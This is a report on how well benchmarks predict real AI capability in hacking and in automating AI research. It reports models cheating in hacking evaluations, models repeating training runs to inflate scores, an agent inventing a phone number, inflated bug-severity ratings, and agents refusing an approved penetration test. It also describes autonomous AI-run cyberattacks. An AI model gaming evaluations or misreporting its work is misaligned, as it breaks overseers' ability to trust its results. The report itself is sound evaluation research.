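| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About level with Opus 4.5 on AISI's puzzles | The Last Ones: fewer steps than Sonnet 4.5 |
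| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench | The Last Ones: finished 1 of 10, 17 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 22 Irregular challenges | Zero Energy: never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 22 Irregular challenges | Zero Energy: finished 11 of 11 |

When models still had room to improve on the isolated tests, those tests usually ranked them in the right broad order. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 on both the isolated tests and the simulated networks, and Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both. But a tester could not have predicted from a rise from 52% to about 70% on expert puzzles that models were about to go from never finishing an attack to sometimes finishing one. Tests on which models already scored near the maximum were even less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same on Irregular's 22 challenges, but on Zero Energy one always failed and the other always succeeded.

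Either kind of score can also mislead unless evaluators check how the model got it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports AISI's finding that all five models in one set of hacking evaluations attempted to cheat.

### AgentCyberRange

Most of these comparisons rely on AISI's own tests, which outsiders can't rerun. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Fudan University, offers an independent comparison that anyone can repeat. It has two sets of tasks. One contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and a system gets credit for each flaw it finds and shows to be exploitable. The other consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. The web tasks are harder than typical puzzles because the system has to find the flaws itself, but each flaw is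 still independent of the others.

Six AI systems attempted both sets three times, and these are their average success rates when they received nothing except a starting address.

| Model | Web application flaws | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
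| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The systems rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a correlation of 0.81. With only six systems, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98. Among the five systems below GPT-5.5, the correlation is 0.95. A straight line through their results would predict a score of about 17% for GPT-5.5 on the networks, but it scored almost twice that. The proxy worked well for those five systems but not for the most capable one, whose abilities safety testers most need to estimate accurately.

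That gap may not come entirely from the models, because GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and Opus 4.7 ran in Anthropic's, Claude Code. Opus 4.7 also stopped 12 trials on safety grounds, and Liu, Dai and colleagues left those out of its score.

Their experiments with hints help show what a range adds. When GPT-5.5 was told where the weak points were and what kind of weakness to expect, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks. Finding the weaknesses was thus a large part of the difficulty, but the model still failed more than half of the tasks with hints. On the networks, the agents wasted effort on machines with no usable weakness. After taking over a machine, they also often failed to search it properly for information that would have led them to the next. An isolated puzzle rarely reveals either failing, since it has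 no decoys and ends when the model finds the flag.

### Networks with nobody defending them

The most serious objection to AISI's range results is that The Last Ones has no security team and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A company's security team may notice an intruder, cut off the machine it is using and change the passwords it has stolen. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

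The objection still partly applies to Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI system investigating alerts or responding to them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a security team watching the network a long time to act. Repeated attempts would also be riskier on a defended network. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders and make the next four attempts harder.

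Some of the ranges built by Liu, Dai and colleagues did include defenses, such as antivirus software, traps for intruders and an AI agent acting as a defender. The attacking systems could often adapt when antivirus software removed their tools, but they were noisy, repeatedly setting off traps and leaving warnings in the logs. This is some reason to expect that active defenders would catch many of these attacks. However, the strongest system in the study was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's Astra models have since surpassed. Noise in a range that doesn't penalize it, such as The Last Ones, would also be poor evidence that a model can't operate quietly.

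Other omissions could make the ranges either easier or harder than reality. Zero Energy had no cloud services, no employees and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a real company. An attacker on a real network would have more to search through, but also more possible ways in. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the test is better evidence that they can spread through a network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

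The lack of active defenders in The Last Ones matters less for some targets than for others. The range is much more like a small firm with nobody watching its systems overnight than like a bank, so its results already come close to establishing the danger to such a firm. They can neither establish nor rule out the danger to a bank. AISI is planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but even a simulated defender would only approximate the people who protect a working network.

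## Hacking tests with live networks and human participants

If the owner of a working network agrees to an attack on it, testers don't have to guess how closely a simulation resembles a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals and several AI agents searched the network for weaknesses an attacker could use.

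### Professionals and agents on a university network

The professionals received $2,000 each, had the same access as an ordinary student, and worked for up to ten hours. Lin and colleagues scored each confirmed weakness for its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it, then added up the scores.

The best professional came first with 111.4 points. ARTEMIS, an agent system Lin and colleagues built, came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine people. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents and passes their findings to a checker before reporting them. ARTEMIS's high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring rule, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of confirmed weaknesses.

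The professionals were more reliable than ARTEMIS. They submitted 71 findings, and all but two counted. Two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were false alarms and one was a duplicate. In one case the agent reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. ARTEMIS worked through text commands, so it also had trouble with graphical controls and missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. But both versions got into an old server that none of the professionals could get into, because their browsers would not open its page.

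The cheaper version of ARTEMIS, running on GPT-5, came seventh overall and cost about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. The version that came second used several models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the time people spent filtering out false alarms.

Lin and colleagues also ran one version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and had puzzle scores for two of the other agents.

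| Agent system and model | Cybench puzzles solved | Valid findings on the live network | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | no score | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | no score | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

With GPT-5 as the model, switching from CyAgent to ARTEMIS barely changed the puzzle score but nearly tripled the score on the live network. Puzzles are short, so they give little advantage to a system that can divide up the work and keep going. On the live network, Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings near the end of the ten hours. Within CyAgent, GPT-5 scored well above Sonnet 4 on the puzzles but slightly below it on the live network.

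Each system had only one scored run on the network, so chance could explain a gap as small as the last one. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of the models each one used. That is doubtful, because the better version mainly used Sonnet 4, which was weaker on puzzles, and also had a changing group of supervisors.

Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and did not refuse. A tester who had tried only Claude Code might have concluded that its model couldn't do the work.

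Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it then found each of them at least once. Much of the difficulty was in knowing where to look, as it was in the Fudan group's simulated networks.

Even this test fell short of a real attack. Security professionals usually spend one to two weeks on such a job. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

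### People with chatbots, then agents without people

The university test measured what agents could do by themselves. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people, using a randomized controlled trial of 157 participants at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three end-to-end simulated attacks, half with access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half without AI.

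Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. A trial of this size can't measure such gaps precisely. If, for example, half of the participants were novices and about half of the novices finished, even a 20-point gap could be due to chance. As in the biology trial, too few people finished the difficult tasks to show whether AI made them somewhat easier.

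Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them at every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a very different result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck.

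The trial was a well-designed sample of what people could do with AI in 2025, but its result was out of date before it was published. Recruiting people, running sessions and analyzing the data took many months, and Opus 4.6 came out shortly after the last session. The tasks stayed useful longer than the result because RAND could reuse them at almost no cost, but they may not be useful for much longer because agents have already saturated them.

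The models improved between the studies, and an agent took over the work that a person had done with a chatbot's advice.

| | Model advises a person | Model acts as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks | No RAND test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No RAND test | Solved every challenge in under an hour |

The studies can't show how much each change contributed because two of the four combinations are missing. Other evidence suggests that replacing the person mattered a good deal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an estimate by the firm Lyptus Research of how long an expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can solve half the time. The length of those tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching about three hours for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 came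 out about six months earlier, so by that trend it should have managed tasks about half as long. Better models could account for some of the newly solved challenges, but one doubling seems too little to explain a change from almost universal failure in eight hours to complete success in one.

The ARTEMIS results support the same conclusion. Models from 2025, acting as agents, found serious weaknesses in a real network during the same autumn that people using such models as chatbots were failing RAND's challenges. This evidence is indirect because the tasks were different. Running the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges would be a more direct test and would probably cost very little.

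A setup between these two also gave a moderate result. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang for attackers who run programs they don't understand, describes a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those given AI-written code, which they still had to use themselves, got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

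This limits what a trial with people can rule out. In the biology trial, someone still had to handle the cells, however good the model's advice was, but a hacker can hand the whole task to an AI agent. A trial that measures how much a chatbot improves a novice's hacking may therefore find little uplift even when the same novice could install an agent and have it carry out the complete attack. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluators now need targets with active defenders, which cost much more to build and produce results that depend on the defenders' skill.

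### Owners who tested their own systems

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes a two-week exercise in which AI models attacked a separate copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy had the same defenses as the original but held no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work.

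Several models found serious flaws that AISI hadn't known about. One model, at a cost of less than £150, combined five steps into an attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers said their routine reviews would probably have missed it. The skills involved were much like those that AISI's simulated networks test, so the exercise supports using those simulations as samples of real attacks. A basic commercial alarm system missed all the agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal. This is better evidence about detection than a network with no alarms can give, although nobody was trying to stop the agent.

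Reading source code was the easiest method to start, and it produced the most reports of severe flaws. Many of those reports were exaggerated or described problems that another part of the system already prevented. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time.

British government departments had a similar experience. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings from a month of work across nine organizations. The models cost £13,000 to use, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical, and others were already known and under control. The Centre found that many leading models were about equally good at scanning code when teams organized the work well. If that holds elsewhere, a benchmark that ranks models with one fixed setup will be a poor guide to which team finds the most flaws.

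### Attacks by criminals and states

Real attacks are the outcome that tests try to predict, but they are a poor way to measure what a model can do. In September 2025, a group probably linked to China used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded. According to MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attacks, human operators divided the work into separate tasks for the agents.

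A year later, attackers were leaving more of the work to agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal operation run for money. In November 2026 Google reported what it believes was the first attack run by AI with no human involved at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google noted that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces.

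Reports from national agencies followed within two weeks. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks by AI agents on Swiss organizations, four of them successful. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Italy's response team had seen agents break into many systems within hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as missing passwords and configuration mistakes, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

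In December, the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, and related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

Victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so four successes in five attacks can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed. Larger collections have the same problem. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used or probably used AI. It classes 25 as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as AI helping a person. The count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Some of that rise may come from investigators looking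 harder for AI, and *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that it counts published reports rather than attacks.

### Flaws in widely used software

Defenders' use of AI provides another kind of evidence. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organizations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links this work to CyberGym, a benchmark on which models found under 20% of flaws in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic writes that, over the same period, the bug reports models sent to volunteer maintainers of free software went from mostly worthless to high quality.

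The security firm VulnCheck is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public figures as of early November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially cataloged flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic.

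The 0.6% success rate that comes from dividing 217 by 37,966 is a misleading measure of what the models can do. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had only had time to review about 6,000. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed. About 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed, a share that depends on how quickly the maintainers work as well as on whether the flaws are real. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

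VulnCheck's stronger evidence is about the quality of the findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. Claude's severity ratings were also inflated. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

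A model can do very well on CyberGym and still produce reports like those, because the benchmark tests models on flaws that are known to exist. Real software is mostly sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, 20 of them flawed, and a model catches 85% of the flaws but wrongly flags 1% of the sound sections. It will report 17 real flaws and about 100 false ones, so about 15% of its reports will be correct. A benchmark that counts only the flaws found doesn't measure these false reports.

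### What earlier tests had foretold

Benchmarks had correctly shown that AI models were getting better at hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, argues that the latest hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone who followed the trend lines. But the scores did not show when attackers would begin to use those abilities on a large scale.

The espionage campaign of September 2025 came about seven months before any model finished AISI's simulated network attack. Lin and colleagues note that leading models then scored around 50% or less on hacking benchmarks, though attackers were already using them successfully. The human operators could help the agents through tasks the models couldn't complete alone. Anyone who had relied on tests of unaided models to rule out serious misuse would have been wrong. Anthropic now expects the software attackers build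 around a model to be a better sign of which attackers are most dangerous than the techniques they ask the model for. This fits the large effect that ARTEMIS had on GPT-5.

The simulated networks were better at predicting what kind of target would be vulnerable. In April 2026 AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and the attacks that agencies reported that autumn mostly used old, avoidable weaknesses. The agents in the Fudan group's simulations were also noisy, which matches what Google saw in practice. However, nobody has shown that Mythos carried out the reported attacks, so the match concerns AI capability in general rather than one model's score.

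Success rates on a single target can also make mass attacks look less dangerous than they are. TechInformed, covering the International AI Safety Report, reported that AI still couldn't run reliable end-to-end attacks without humans. Criminals who don't care which companies they hit may not need reliability. An agent that succeeds against one company in a hundred will break into about a hundred if it tries ten thousand, but ten attempts on a test range would most likely produce no successes.

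More capability doesn't always mean more harm, either. Two flaws among Anthropic's 442 were exploited, which is weak evidence that the others were harmless, because a flaw is of little use to an attacker if a defender finds and fixes it first. CyberScoop (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that in the first half of 2026, attackers were about as likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws as any others. VulnCheck's researcher told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply from the year before, but the number exploited had not grown.

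Google's figures look more worrying. It counted 22 exploited flaws in August 2026 that the software's makers had not known about, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because Google counted only unknown flaws and the increase came after the period VulnCheck studied. One month is too little to establish a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of those flaws the attackers had found with AI.

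Harm can also grow without any new model. The Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools freely available online has nearly doubled since October. Someone who couldn't build such a tool can now download one, and that change wouldn't appear in any model's test scores.

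## Coding benchmarks and real AI research

A model that could do AI research would pose a different danger from one that could help make a virus, because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Better models would help build even better ones, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. That would leave governments and safety researchers far less time to respond. OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher, but it acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory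 safety rules.

Testers can compare coding benchmarks with real AI research, because AI companies use their models for research every day and can record what happens. They can't check a virology quiz this way, because no one may release a pathogen to test it. However, outsiders see only what the companies publish, and a count of completed tasks doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the research.

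### Tests that a program can grade

Most of the proxies test programming. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a fault reported in a real open-source project. A program then runs tests written by the people who made the original fix. Other benchmarks are closer to research. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems under time limits, and in PostTrainBench agents try to improve small language models.

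Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, gives agents 24 hours and one graphics processor to compress a body of text as much as possible. The compressed file must reproduce the text exactly, so the score is objective. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 bits per byte in a run that cost $443. That is about 0.6% more than the 1.2435 achieved by nncp, a specialized compression program.

Such scores are objective and easy to repeat, but METR (2026) lists reasons to doubt them as evidence about research speed. Most of these benchmarks have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. Many of the problems are also unlike those at a leading AI company. An agent might do well on a textbook problem but be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimized heavily.

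The best-known proxy combines many tasks into one number. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers defined a model's 50% time horizon much as Lyptus Research measured hacking ability, by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. They timed people on tasks from RE-Bench and another collection, HCAST, plus 66 shorter ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

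$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It is the same curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If $\beta$ were 0.86, o3 would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 22 minutes.

Forecasters have relied heavily on this measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." But a two-hour horizon describes the kind of task METR could time and grade. It doesn't imply that a model can take over any two hours of a researcher's day. By November 2026, skills relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty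 and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Developers working on their own projects

In early 2025, METR had already found a large gap between coding scores and practical help. Leading models were by then solving more than half of the problems in the main version of SWE-bench. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

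That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR's later data suggested that AI was speeding developers up. Developers who returned for a second round took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither figure was statistically significant. The experiment was also becoming hard to run because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they might have had to do unaided. AI probably helps those people and tasks most, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

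The developers' mistaken belief matters for companies that ask their own staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

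Part of the gap between scores and usefulness comes from what automatic tests leave out. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because it was untidy or had too few tests of its own. METR later showed AI solutions from SWE-bench to maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected code may have needed only small repairs.

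A benchmark with this flaw can still rank models correctly if higher-scoring models also write acceptable code more often, but it overstates how much of a developer's job the models could do.

Epoch AI, a research group, tried a broader sample by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In a smaller attempt in February, AI had failed every task. A report can meet most of its criteria and still contain an error that makes it useless, so the 65% average doesn't mean that the models finished two-thirds of the jobs.

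### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

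On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a method that achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the two methods at similar training times. Even that small gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. The technique that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced did not improve performance.

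Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. The transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance makes a score vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A grading program that used only the final score would have counted this as progress, and Epoch AI's staff found it only because they checked the work.

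Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, so they no longer had to think of the idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, rebuilding part of the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that models still have difficulty carrying out an idea they already know.

This result covers one innovation, which Epoch AI chose because it worked. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail and never publish them, so 15% of a successful paper's gain isn't 15% of what an average researcher would achieve with the same resources. The agent's false claims of success are more worrying for anyone who hopes to delegate research, because someone has to check everything it reports.

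### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used questions that had no single score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that analyzes tables could detect a change in the character of its incoming data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

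They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors had predicted how it would go, and their forecasts were wrong in an informative way. (Eleven of them answered some of the questions.)

| What the coauthors expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| A 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance (median) | Two clear rejections |
| A 60% chance of findings that would interest the original authors (median) | A few minor findings did |
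| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors the agent couldn't fix | The agents did all of the engineering |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | The agents dropped ideas after small, weak experiments |
| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting of results | The logs showed no significant misrepresentation in the papers |

The agents repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to do things like deal with a bug in the agent software, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled those the original authors had started with.

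The agents failed at deciding what to do with the evidence. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

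Reviewing at AI conferences is unreliable. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected on a second review. The original authors were also not neutral, because they had spent months on their own answers and knew that AI had written the papers. But scores this low, with specific complaints about hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions, are hard to explain by chance or rivalry. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced many of the same faults, although that agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all its money in just over two days.

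The agents here reported their results honestly, while both models in Epoch AI's test inflated theirs, possibly because Epoch AI gave its agents a number to raise and the agents here had to persuade a reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues note that they couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limit applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate what the underlying model can do.

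### The limits of one-off realistic tasks

Many of the same researchers had argued earlier, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train a model on, and because test questions can leak into training data. An agent may also fail a long task over something trivial, such as a website's check that its visitor is human, which makes its score too low. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can't help with each of these obstacles or spend thousands of dollars on every attempt.

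Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding a few long tasks in real settings, where people read the logs and help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials, and it made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

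Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in such trials. Other groups can't easily repeat them, and a handful of runs is too few to rank two models. Judging the results takes a lot of experts' time. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did alone. If a trial is repeated a year later, an agent with internet access may find the answer online instead of working it out.

The samples are also very small. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 2.5%, so the app shows that an agent can do the job but not that it usually would. Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 84%. The two rejected papers are stronger evidence than that figure suggests, because the reviews and logs show why they failed and the rerun failed in similar ways. They still can't show how often today's agents would fail on other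 questions.

### Records from inside the companies

Companies can avoid small samples by counting the tasks their own agents do. For its September 2026 figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

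In November, a second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

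In 2025, o3 had a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take humans almost two hours. OpenAI's agents, using models more than a year newer, were still just under 50% on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. Anyone who had treated o3's METR result as a measure of its ability to do research work would have expected this level of performance much earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success. It estimates that the horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those derived from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those derived from Google's. The internal horizons are only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

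Ratios at 80% success are fragile, however, because some real requests are impossible. If 15% are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve with $\beta = 0.86$, that shortens its 80% horizon from 22 minutes to about four. Impossible requests could therefore account for a fivefold gap with no difference in ability. To account for a 33-fold gap, close to a fifth of all requests would have to be impossible.

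Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they delegate only tasks they expect an agent to complete, the success rate overstates the agent's ability to do the whole job. If they try harder tasks as models improve, a rising success rate understates the progress. OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring the criterion directly, but they cover a changing mix of tasks and rely on an AI to judge success.

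METR, an outside organization, tried to measure the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

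The estimate also depends on a proxy, because METR judged the pace of research by how fast models improved on well-defined tasks, mostly ones with clear answers. If benchmark scores overstate practical ability, the doubling may overstate how much faster Anthropic is making models that can do open-ended work.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would put full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam thinks the internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict such forecasts. They disagree partly about whether gains on gradable tasks will carry over to the rest of research, which neither set of figures measures well.

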